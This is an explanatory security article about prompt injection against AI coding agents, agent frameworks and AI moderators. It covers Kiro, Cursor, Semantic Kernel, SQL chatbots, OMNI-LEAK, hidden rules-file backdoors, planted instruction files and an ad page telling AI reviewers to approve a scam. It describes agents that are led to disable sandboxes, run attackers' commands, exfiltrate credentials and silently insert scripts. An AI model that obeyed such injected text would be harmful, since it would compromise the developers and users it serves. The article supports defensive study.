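Amazon released Kiro on 15 July 2025, and Embrace The Red tested it the same day. Its write-up, *AWS Kiro*, reports that the agent could put every command on its own trusted list or add a malicious MCP server. Amazon fixed both problems by 5 August, in version 0.1.42, without issuing a CVE.

Six months later, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) of the security company Cymulate reported the same weakness in Kiro's file for automatic tasks. In *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, they explain that a project can define a task, such as starting a test server, that runs whenever someone opens the folder. Kiro inherited this feature from Visual Studio Code. Kiro's agent could write to the task file without approval, although Visual Studio Code prevented its own agent from doing so.

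The injected text could be in a project's introductory file, in a code comment or on a web page that the agent found while searching. After the agent added the attacker's task, the command ran with all the developer's permissions the next time the developer opened the project. It could also run in a different editor from the one where the injection happened, because other editors based on Visual Studio Code read the same file.

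The developer had to do three ordinary things: trust the folder, give the agent a task that exposed it to the text, and later reopen the project. The flaw, CVE-2026-10591, has a severity score of 8.8, or 8.6 on the newer version of the scale. *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists 0.11 as the fixed version and says older versions have no workaround. Kiro now requires explicit approval before its agent writes to such files. CISA's entry of 2 June, included in GCVE (2026), records no exploitation.

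Reports disagree about when Amazon fixed Kiro, largely because they confuse two flaws. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) says that Amazon addressed CVE-2026-10591 in June, but illustrates that flaw with a quotation about a different one. The quotation comes from Fishbein's *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (2026), which describes how Kiro's agent could rewrite the user's list of MCP servers.

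Cymulate dates its finding about the task file to 2 February 2026, and Amazon published its bulletin and the CVE on 2 June. Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer reported the flaw in the server list on 11 February. Amazon replied on 3 April that its latest release contained the fix, but did not say which version. Fishbein confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130 and published the details on 20 July. Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for the server list flaw.

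Amazon announced CVE-2026-10591 in June but may have fixed it earlier. The bulletin doesn't give a release date for version 0.11. If that was the release Amazon meant on 3 April, as seems likely, users could install the fix about two months before Amazon told them why they needed it.

Fishbein's finding also shows how easily this weakness returns. Amazon closed a route through an MCP settings file in August 2025, but a similar route was open again in versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16. Kiro's current rule is broader, protecting any file with the relevant name, wherever it is, and everything in the Visual Studio Code settings folder. But Amazon still has to know which names matter, and a new feature could add another.

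### Cursor: a sandbox the agent could overwrite

Cursor's developers had tried to rely less on user approval. By default, version 2 of the editor ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the user. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two ways to escape the sandbox that the security company Cato Networks found.

Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder the command runs in. This was normally the project folder, but the model could choose another, and Cursor would then let the command write there. The sandbox's limits therefore depended partly on the output of the model it was supposed to contain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) officially describes this flaw.

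The other flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Before letting the agent write through a link, Cursor checked whether it led outside the project. If the check failed to find the destination, Cursor should have refused the write. Instead, it used the link's own location, which was inside the project, and allowed the write.

With either flaw, an attacker could overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, and later commands would run without restrictions. The developer only had to ask an ordinary question that led the agent to a poisoned search result or a poisoned reply from a connected service, so Ravia calls the attack zero-click.

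Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later, saying its threat model, the list of dangers it designs against, did not cover misuse of MCP servers. But the server could be a legitimate service, such as a project tracker, that contained some text written by the attacker. Cato took the matter to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, although Cursor didn't confirm the second fix to Cato until 1 June. Ravia mentions no attacks by anyone else. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) gives both flaws a score of 9.8, or 9.3 on the newer scale, and says they affected every version before 3.0.

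The scores of 7.8 for Copilot, 8.8 for Kiro and 9.8 for Cursor are a poor guide to how much the flaws differ in danger. The Copilot and Kiro assessments differ only in that Copilot's classifies the attack as local and Kiro's as coming over a network, although in both cases a stranger's text could reach the agent from the web. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) lists the second Cursor flaw as needing no user interaction, whereas the Copilot and Kiro assessments list some as required. Yet all of these attacks began with a developer giving an agent a normal task.

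In September, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026), an attacker's text could make agents running in DeepSeek's software turn off their file sandbox without approval. DeepSeek fixed the flaw in version 0.1.2-alpha.2.

Even a sandbox without such flaws can let an agent affect the developer's machine. Docker's *Workspace trust*, written for people who run agents in its sandboxes, warns that the agent can still change every file in the project, including editor settings and automatic tasks. By default, these changes appear on the developer's machine at once. If the agent plants a task there, the editor may later run it outside the sandbox. Docker advises developers to review an agent's changes as they would a stranger's pull request.

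### 314 attacks on two editors

The disclosures prove that these attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often they work. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Copilot and Cursor. The researchers put their attacks in rules files, which contain standing instructions on how an agent should write code. Many developers download such files from strangers. The researchers took theirs from a popular public collection and matched each one with a small, well-liked GitHub project of the kind it was written for.

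The researchers wrote 314 attack prompts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods real attackers use. The commands in the prompts came from an open-source library that companies use to check whether their security software detects intrusions. An automated system then gave the editors coding tasks and recorded every command they ran and every file they changed. The editors were tested with models including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

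An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the malicious command. Since a model may reword a command without changing its effect, the system compared commands by meaning as well as exact text. It also tried to exclude the harmless commands that any new project needs. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across the editors and models. The malicious instructions were often plainly worded. One described the theft of access keys as a debugging step, and Cursor wrote that it would find the keys and send them.

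Two features of the test favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues assumed that the developer had let the agent run commands without confirmation, which they say is common. The rates therefore measure how readily the models complied, not how well approval steps work. The attack also came through a rules file, which an agent is supposed to obey. The same models might have resisted more often if the instructions had been on a web page, which an agent has much less reason to obey.

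The models are also old by now. Kiro retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 14 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The Stack reports that when Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot Chat, he found that model the most resistant but could still reliably trick it.

Later results vary widely. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in Khan's issue title every time, and Fishbein's attack on Kiro in early 2026 succeeded within one or two tries. But no injection succeeded in the August test Willison discussed, which covered Anthropic's newest models and safety mode. The attacks differed too much for these results to show a trend. Still, 84% is probably far too high an estimate for the best-protected coding tools of late 2026, though perhaps not for a tool that runs an older model with approvals turned off.

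### Does opening a project mean trusting it?

When developers first open a folder in Visual Studio Code, the editor can ask whether they trust the people who wrote the files in it. If they say no, the editor runs in a restricted mode. Some vendors argue that a developer who says yes has accepted the risk of whatever the project then does.

Developers run other people's code all the time, and building a project or running its tests can execute anything its creators put in it. Long before coding agents existed, a malicious project could take over the computer of someone who trusted it. No editor can prevent that without also preventing useful work.

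Kalendarov and colleagues found that several agents on Windows looked for helper programs in the project folder before the system's folders, so an attacker's program with the right name could run in place of the real one. OpenAI and Cursor closed the researchers' reports in early 2026. OpenAI said that anyone able to replace the program remotely must already have access to the system. Cursor said that findings which need a malicious program "lack an attack vector".

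Kalendarov and colleagues replied that the program can arrive with a downloaded project. In Cursor's command-line tool, injected text could even make the agent create the program itself, so the attacker needed no earlier access. Cursor had not fixed this when the researchers published their findings. GitHub had paid a bounty for a similar flaw in Copilot's command-line tool but had rated it low and had not committed to fixing it, even though the attacker's program ran before the tool showed its trust prompt. Google had acknowledged its version of the flaw but had not released a patch.

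The researchers' better argument is that the trust decision is "a one-time gate", while prompt injection can happen at any point afterwards. A developer might trust a colleague's project on Monday and ask the agent on Thursday to look something up. Whoever wrote the web page it finds has nothing to do with the project, and the developer never agreed to let that person run code. This argument applies to all three main flaws here, since in each the attacker's text could come from outside the project.

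Cursor's prompt asking whether to trust a project is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features. A developer who wants the agent's help in deciding whether a stranger's code is safe therefore has to trust the code first. The company recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted projects. The Hacker News reports that the security company Mindgard found a flaw in Kiro that let a malicious project leak private data whether or not the user had trusted the project. The attack required the user to open the project in a particular way and send the agent a message. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.140, in January 2026.

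AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes a flaw in versions of Kiro before 0.8.140 that let a project with a maliciously named colour theme run code. Amazon treated this as a vulnerability and gave it a CVE, even though it worked only if the user had trusted the project.

The vendors' position is strongest when the harmful material arrives inside the project and nobody has to fool a model. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports a debatable case from September. Settings for the version-control program Git, hidden in a project a developer had received, could run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the eight flaws had no patch when the article appeared. A careful developer might have refused to build or run such a project, but asking an agent to read it seems a much smaller step, and few people would expect that to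 run the project's code. An editor could require separate permissions for reading a project and for running anything from it.

### What an approval is worth

Amazon fixed the Kiro flaws by adding an approval step, and Cursor also says that its agent needs approval to change configuration files. How much this helps depends partly on when approval is required. In Kiro's supervised mode, the agent writes its changes to disk first, and the developer reviews them at the end of the agent's turn and can reject them to restore the old files. That works for ordinary source code, but it would be too late for a settings file that the editor acts on immediately, so Kiro requires approval before the agent writes to protected files. Cursor similarly warns in its documentation that if a project reloads automatically, the agent's changes may run before anyone has reviewed them.

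Fishbein found that Kiro sometimes warned users that the list of MCP servers had changed and asked for their approval, but loaded the new list even if they refused.

Even a working approval step depends on what the developer can see. In Fishbein's demonstration, the developer agreed only to fetch a web page, which looked like normal technical documentation because the instructions were invisible. Kiro then reported that it had written a file but did not show the contents. Kalendarov and colleagues describe a similar problem in Cursor's command-line tool, where a program the agent was creating appeared on screen as a block of encoded text, so even a careful developer could have looked at it without learning what it did.

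People can also get used to approving requests without reading them, because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon and nearly every request is harmless. Ravia says that Cursor introduced its automatic sandbox to prevent this "approval-fatigue". Liu and colleagues cite frequent requests from developers who want their agents to run commands without asking. Cursor offers a mode that does this but tells people never to use it. None of the three main attacks depended on a careless approval, so we can't tell from them how often one would have been enough.

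Stepankin expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but thinks that for now people have to monitor what the agent does. Fishbein trusts both the model and the person less. She says the editor itself has to guard against dangerous actions, even when injected text has completely misled the model.

Approval prompts can help if editors use them sparingly. A developer may notice a single unexpected request to change a security setting, but is much less likely to notice it after forty requests to run tests. For routine commands, a sandbox is better protection, as long as the agent cannot alter it. Kiro 1.3.0 added a sandbox option that lets developers limit what the agent's shell commands can reach.

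## Semantic Kernel and poisoned rules files: code written by the model

The attacks on Copilot, Kiro and Cursor made an agent misuse its own tools. An attacker can also do harm through what a model writes, if something later treats that text as code. Sometimes an application asks the model for a search term or a database query and treats the answer as code before anyone has seen it. In other cases, a developer accepts code that the model wrote for a product, and months later it may harm people who have never used the model.

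### A hotel search that could run programs

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Developers use it to tell a model which functions their application offers. When the model requests a function, the framework calls it with values the model has chosen. *When Prompts Become Shells* (Microsoft, 2026) describes two flaws in the framework that could allow injected text to trigger remote code execution.

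To demonstrate one of them, the company's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel discards hotels in other cities before ranking the rest. To filter them, the Python version of the framework wrote a one-line program that compared each hotel's city with the requested one. The framework pasted the city supplied by the model into that line between quotation marks and ran the result as code.

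A value containing a quotation mark could therefore end the city's name early, and Python would treat the rest as part of the program. The same mistake causes SQL injection. Even an ordinary search for L'Aquila would probably have broken the filter because of the apostrophe.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger. Before running a filter, the framework checked that it had the expected form and contained no names from a list of dangerous functions. It also removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the filter ran. The researchers bypassed these protections with a value that kept the expected form, used names missing from the list, and reached the forbidden functions through Python's internal objects. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator on the computer running the agent.

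The attack required a way to get text to the agent and an application that used Semantic Kernel's in-memory data store with its default search filter. Microsoft's March 2026 record describes a simpler attack that involves no model, in which someone sends a malicious filter directly to an application that accepts filters from its users. That supports the researchers' view that the fault lay in the framework. The model let attackers reach the flaw in applications where they could supply only ordinary language.

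Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw. Filters may now contain only comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a short list of safe functions, and the only variable they may name is the record being checked. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-26030, with the maximum severity score of 10. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 20 February, and in March Microsoft also recorded none and rated exploitation "unlikely". As a workaround, Microsoft advised against using the in-memory store in production, so developers who used it only for prototypes had little exposure.

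### A sandbox with a door the model could open

The other flaw was in the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. The framework can send Python code written by a model to a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The model may run any code there, because the code can't access the computer where the agent runs. Helper functions on that computer copy files into and out of the sandbox.

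Someone had mistakenly marked the download helper as a function the model could call. The model could therefore choose where on the agent's computer to save a downloaded file, and nothing checked the location. Injected text could make the model write a harmful script in the sandbox and save it where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. The attacker didn't have to break the sandbox because, as with Cursor's choice of working directory, its limits depended on a value the model supplied.

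The upload helper had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any file location, so injected text could make the agent copy a private file, such as an access key, from its computer into the sandbox.

Microsoft fixed the download flaw in .NET version 1.71.0 by hiding the function from the model, so only the developer's own code can call it. A new check also limits where the function may save files, and developers can turn on similar checks for uploads. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives CVE-2026-25592 a score of 10, and CISA recorded no exploitation as of 9 February.

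Both fixes were public in February, before Microsoft explained the attacks on 7 May. A company can't tell from installing an update whether someone attacked it earlier, so Microsoft also published searches that customers can run on their logs, for example to find an agent that unexpectedly started other programs.

Callahan reports in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* that Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point disclosed 11 vulnerabilities in six other frameworks at Black Hat in August 2026. Some were old types of flaw, such as path traversal, in which an attacker makes software use a file outside its permitted folder.

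### Questions turned into database queries

In the hotel search, the model supplied one value and the framework wrote the code around it. In some other applications, the model writes all of the code. For example, a chatbot on a shop's website may use a model to turn a customer's question into an SQL query. The chatbot then runs the query on the shop's database and uses the model again to put the result into words.

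In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) named the resulting attack prompt-to-SQL injection. They built a job advert website with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot would delete a table or list every user's details if a visitor asked in plain English.

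The researchers then added rules to the prompt forbidding the chatbot from changing any data or showing one user's records to another. Simple requests to break the rules now failed, but slightly more elaborate ones succeeded in all 30 attempts.

A parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, would not have helped here because the model writes the command itself. The defence can therefore fail even inside a database application, where it normally works.

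Anyone could post a job advert, and the chatbot read the adverts when it answered other people's questions, so an attacker could manipulate the chatbot without using it. One poisoned advert made it tell users that there were no jobs. This worked every time on a chatbot that could run one query per question, and in 60% of attempts on one that could run several. Another advert made the second kind of chatbot replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The chatbot then answered the user's original question without mentioning the change.

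Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models. Most of the attacks worked on models that could run the chatbot reliably, although the researchers had to simplify many of the prompts for weaker models. GPT-4 resisted best, and they could not reproduce the email attack on it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tried similar techniques on newer models in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, and none succeeded. They didn't refine the prompts, however, so a determined attacker might have done better.

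### OMNI-LEAK: borrowing a privileged user's access

Pedro and colleagues had given their chatbot full access to the database, which a careful company would not do. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with access control and three agents: an orchestrator that received the user's request and divided up the work, an SQL agent that queried a database of employees, and a notification agent that sent emails.

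The database had a public table and a private one with the employees' Social Security numbers. The SQL agent could read the private table only when the person using the system had permission to see it, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers with any prompt.

The attacker instead put an instruction in the public table, in the field for a department's name. When someone with permission later asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the SQL agent would read the instruction, fetch the private numbers and tell the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the system correctly checked the user's authority but then used it for the attacker.

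The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, only one of which relied on knowing how the database was organised. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

| Model | Questions per leak, attacker knows the database | Questions per leak, attacker does not |
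|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, which made no consistent difference. For o4-mini, the 500 represents a single leak in all 3,000 runs. Hiding the database's structure cut GPT-4.1's leaks by roughly half or more, though Naik and colleagues say it offers little protection, which is fair for Gemini.

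Claude Sonnet 4 did not keep its perfect score in other setups. In a version without the notification agent, the attacker's text included an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. Claude leaked the data about once in 78 questions with the smallest database, and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. The researchers suspect that its training had made it wary of unfamiliar email addresses in particular.

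They also made Claude the orchestrator, with GPT-4.1 mini running the other two agents. This system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the attacker's instruction when it reported back, so the text Claude received was not obviously suspicious. A company that uses its best model only to supervise may therefore gain very little from it.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, has permission to see the private table and retrieves the poisoned record, so a leak would probably take longer at most companies. The attacks also made the system less accurate, which someone might have noticed. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack but only 62% to 78% during one.

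This was a simulation with models from 2025. The researchers did not specify how an outsider would get text into the table, though they suggest that a company might automatically file customers' complaints in a database that the agent reads.

### The Rules File Backdoor

When a model writes code for a product, a developer has time to review it first. The Rules File Backdoor, an attack that Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025, makes that review less useful. It works through rules files, which Liu and colleagues also used in their attacks.

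In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) used invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file, so a person who opened it would see only ordinary advice. Karliner then asked Cursor to create a simple web page. The page contained an extra line that loaded a script from an outside website, and Cursor's reply didn't mention it. SC Media reports that Copilot did the same, and that the hidden text described the script as company policy and told the assistant not to mention it.

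If a developer published such a page, the attacker's script would run in every visitor's browser. The rules file would also affect whatever the assistant wrote next for anyone on the team, and would often remain in copies of the project.

Karliner lists subtler flaws a hidden rule could introduce, such as weak encryption, a login check with a gap, or code that leaks passwords. The demonstrations covered only the added script, and Karliner gives no success rates.

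Cursor replied in March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and held to that after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting what Copilot suggests. Karliner's timeline lists no fix for either assistant. On 1 May, however, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text.

The companies have a point, because a developer who installs a stranger's rules file has chosen to trust it. But neither that developer nor a colleague checking the file could have seen the hidden text, which didn't show up in GitHub's pull requests either. GitHub's warning addresses hidden text but not harmful rules in plain English, which Liu and colleagues found often worked.

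### Poisoned instruction files in real attacks

Attackers have since used files like these. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (May 2026) described a campaign that the security company Socket had found, involving more than 34 malicious software packages. The attackers planted altered instruction files for Cursor and Claude Code, with hidden text meant to make the assistants search for credentials and send them out.

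The following month, a worm called Miasma reached a code repository belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service through a contributor's compromised account. According to Forkast, it added a rule that Cursor would always apply, along with settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code. All of them led to the same credential-stealing program. Only the Cursor rule depended on a model following written instructions, since ordinary software acts on the other files.

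In October, Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious, Marc David writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026). The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't find out how the file got there. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) names OpenAI's Codex as the target. In Forever Security's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

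These attackers wanted to steal credentials or install malware through the developer's own agent. There appears to be no public case of Pillar's main worry, a hidden rule that weakens the code of a product people then use. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because an insecure line of code looks the same whether an attacker requested it or the model made a mistake.

### Treating the model's output as untrusted

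After the Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft concluded that "any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." Web developers have treated visitors' text this way for decades. How well this rule works for models depends on what the application does with the output.

Typed parameters work best when the application needs only a value. Each accepts one kind of value, such as a date, a number or an item from a fixed list. If Semantic Kernel had compared the model's city with the stored names, without writing a program around it, there would have been no flaw. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian similarly recommend that, in an assistant that looks up concerts, the model should supply only the concert's identifier and the application should work out which web address to contact.

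They also tested a weaker version of this idea, in which the model could request any address but the prompt listed the permitted ones. Direct requests for other addresses failed on all seven models. An instruction hidden in a concert review made Llama 3.3 fetch private user records in all ten trials, while the other six models resisted. Llama had obeyed in only six trials without the list, but this comparison doesn't show that the list made it more vulnerable, because the researchers also changed the attack to claim that the list now included the forbidden address. The successful attacks show that a rule in a prompt can fail where the same rule in the application's code would not.

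Typed parameters don't ensure that a valid value is the one the user wanted. The attacker's address in OMNI-LEAK, for example, was a valid email address. To reject it, the application would have to compare it with the recipient the user intended.

When the model writes a whole query, the application can restrict what that query may do. Pedro and colleagues tried this on an online bookshop. A database account that could only read data stopped the chatbot from deleting or changing records. To stop it from revealing other customers' details, they automatically rewrote each query, in about two milliseconds, so that it could access only the current user's records.

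Neither measure stopped the attack that made the chatbot give a false answer, because the query was legitimate and the false information was in the data it returned. Only a second model, which inspected the results for injected text, caught it, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could fool this model too. Restricting queries wouldn't have stopped OMNI-LEAK either, since the user was allowed to see the private table. Naik and colleagues recommend checking every message between agents and alerting a person to anything suspicious, but they didn't test how well this works.

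Isolated execution suits applications that must run whatever code the model writes. It protects the computer outside the sandbox, but not any private data that the application puts inside. The application also has to get results out of the sandbox, and Semantic Kernel's download function shows how easily that route can become the weak point. A sandbox does not help against the Rules File Backdoor, because the assistant could write the poisoned web page inside it and the developer would then publish the page.

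That leaves code review, which is possible only if there is time before the code runs. Nobody could have reviewed the hotel filter, because Semantic Kernel ran it immediately. The rule behind the extra script in Karliner's web page was hidden, but the script itself was visible in the code, so a reviewer looking for unexpected links to outside sites would probably have found it. A small gap in a login check would be much harder to spot, especially for someone who has come to trust the assistant. Karliner therefore also recommends reviewing rules files as strictly as program code, with a tool that reveals hidden characters. Reviewing the file could prevent flaws that reviewers would otherwise have to find in the code the assistant writes afterwards.

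## An advertisement that gave orders to its AI reviewer

An attacker can succeed without running code or stealing data, as in the example of the fraudulent invoice, where one wrong verdict from the purchasing manager's assistant was enough. By December 2025, someone had put instructions on a real web page telling AI systems that check advertisements to approve a scam.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the page in *Fooling AI Agents*. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its purchase button led to a shop on another site. Its code also contained text that human visitors could not see. This text posed as new instructions from the reviewing system's operator, said that compliance staff had already checked the ad, and told the system to approve it.

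Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. All had the same goal, but they hid or disguised the text in different ways, which the page's author had labelled in the code. Repetition makes it more likely that one copy will reach the model even if a security tool removes the others, but it also gives a scanner 24 chances to detect the attack. The labels look like a list of things to try, so the page may have been partly an experiment.

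### No confirmed victim

Nobody has shown that the page fooled a reviewer, and Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking agent in real use. Unit 42 doesn't name a platform that ran the ad or a customer who lost money, so there is no particular product to check for a fix.

Unit 42's figures from its monitoring of the web also measure attempts. Of the injections it detected, 9.5% were meant to get harmful content past an AI moderator. The researchers graded attacks by intent because they had little information about which ones worked.

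Some later accounts claim more than Unit 42 reported. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* calls this the first documented case of prompt injection defeating a commercial moderation system. It also says that the page used 24 separate techniques, although Unit 42 identified only 22 in all the attacks it studied. Unit 42 is partly to blame for the confusion. Its heading calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, and it admitted only at the end of the passage that it knew of no successful attack.

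### A conference that tested its reviewers

Better evidence that AI reviewers follow instructions in the material they are judging comes from academic publishing. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let some reviewers use language models for limited help, while others agreed not to use them. The organisers added hidden instructions to every submitted paper to find out who had broken that agreement.

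*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The instructions told a model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model that read the hidden text.

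They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked each one in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was reporting them. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

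We can't infer from this how often an AI ad reviewer would approve a scam. Including two odd phrases is harmless, and a model has more reason to resist an instruction to approve something fraudulent. The people reviewing papers had also probably used general-purpose chatbots, without the protections that a moderation company might add. Still, hundreds of people gave a model a paper to assess, and the model followed instructions in the paper.

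Authors had already hidden text in their papers to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the response of the conference ICML, which considered this misconduct even though its reviewers were not supposed to use AI. ICML compared the authors to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. An advertising platform could adopt the same rule and penalise anyone who plants instructions for its AI reviewer, without having to prove that the instructions worked.

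### How automated moderation works

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. That is far more than people could read, which helps explain why platforms use AI to review ads. AI is also fast. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new ads in one of its main search formats, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*.

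A moderation system usually combines several kinds of check. The simplest are rules, which ordinary software applies. A rule might reject any ad that links to a known scam site or comes from an account that uses a stolen credit card. Text in the ad can't make the software ignore a rule, but rules catch only the problems that someone thought to list.

Classifiers can recognise things that nobody has listed. Developers train these models on examples that people have labelled, such as scams and honest ads. A classifier gives each new item a score, and the system acts on items that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more scams but also flags more honest ads.

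Some platforms also use a language model as a judge, which reads the written policy and the item and returns a verdict, often with reasons. An operator can change the policy without collecting thousands of new examples, and the judge may distinguish a scam from an article warning about one. But the policy and the item are in the same input, so the item can contain instructions that conflict with the policy. A classifier that returns only a score has no written instructions for an attacker to replace, though an attacker can still mislead it.

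AI assistants have similar checks before and after the main model. An input filter examines the user's request and any documents that come with it. Some, including one that Microsoft uses with Copilot, look specifically for injected instructions. An output filter examines the model's answer before the user sees it or a tool acts on it. It can catch harm that was not apparent in the input, such as an answer containing another customer's bank details.

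### Three different failures

The hidden text on the scam page was an attempt to make the AI reviewer obey the advertisement it was judging. A reviewer might recognise the glasses as a scam and still approve them, because it mistakes the hidden text for its operator's instructions. Training it on more examples of scams would do little to prevent this.

Even a filter that correctly judges every sentence it can read can fail if the main model later acts on different text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that a researcher at the security company Adversa had used a web page to make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's conversation. The filter could not read the page's instructions, but the model could recover them.

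Adversa reported the Grok flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond to The Register. No public report of a fix had appeared by early December. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the attack as a controlled demonstration, and no one is known to have used it against real users.

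The third failure is misclassification, where the filter receives the right text and follows its operator's instructions but still gets the answer wrong. Scammers can benefit from this without prompt injection. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* reports that fake virus warnings were among the ads that got through. Better training data or a different threshold can reduce such mistakes.

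These mistakes are hard for a platform to count from the inside. Google says it stopped more than 99% of the 8.3 billion ads it caught before anyone saw them, which leaves up to 83 million that people may have seen. Deceptive ads that Google never recognised aren't included in the 8.3 billion, so the percentage doesn't measure what share of all deceptive ads Google stops.

### Ninety-nine catches and 5,000 false alarms

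Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose a platform checks a million items, of which 100 contain injected instructions. Its filter detects 99% of the injected items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

| | Injected items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
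| Flagged | 99 | about 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 994,900 |

The filter has flagged about 5,100 items, and fewer than 2% of them contain an injection. If *b* is the share of all items that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In this example *b* is only 0.0001, so the filter flags about 50 times as many harmless items as injected ones.

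Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch one more attack but barely change the proportion of flags that are correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of them correct. The proportion also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million items were injected, about two in three of the original filter's flags would be correct.

The original filter is still useful. An item it flags is nearly 200 times as likely to contain an injection as one picked at random, and only one of the almost 995,000 items it lets through contains an injection. Whether that is good enough depends on what the platform does with the flags.

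### Blocking, flagging and human review

If the platform blocks everything the filter flags, it will block about 50 honest ads for every injected one. That might be acceptable if a second check releases the honest ads within minutes. It would be much worse if the platform suspended the advertiser's whole account after each flag, since a small business may depend on its ads. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025. It says it made 80% fewer incorrect suspensions, but we can't work out from that percentage how many honest businesses it still suspended.

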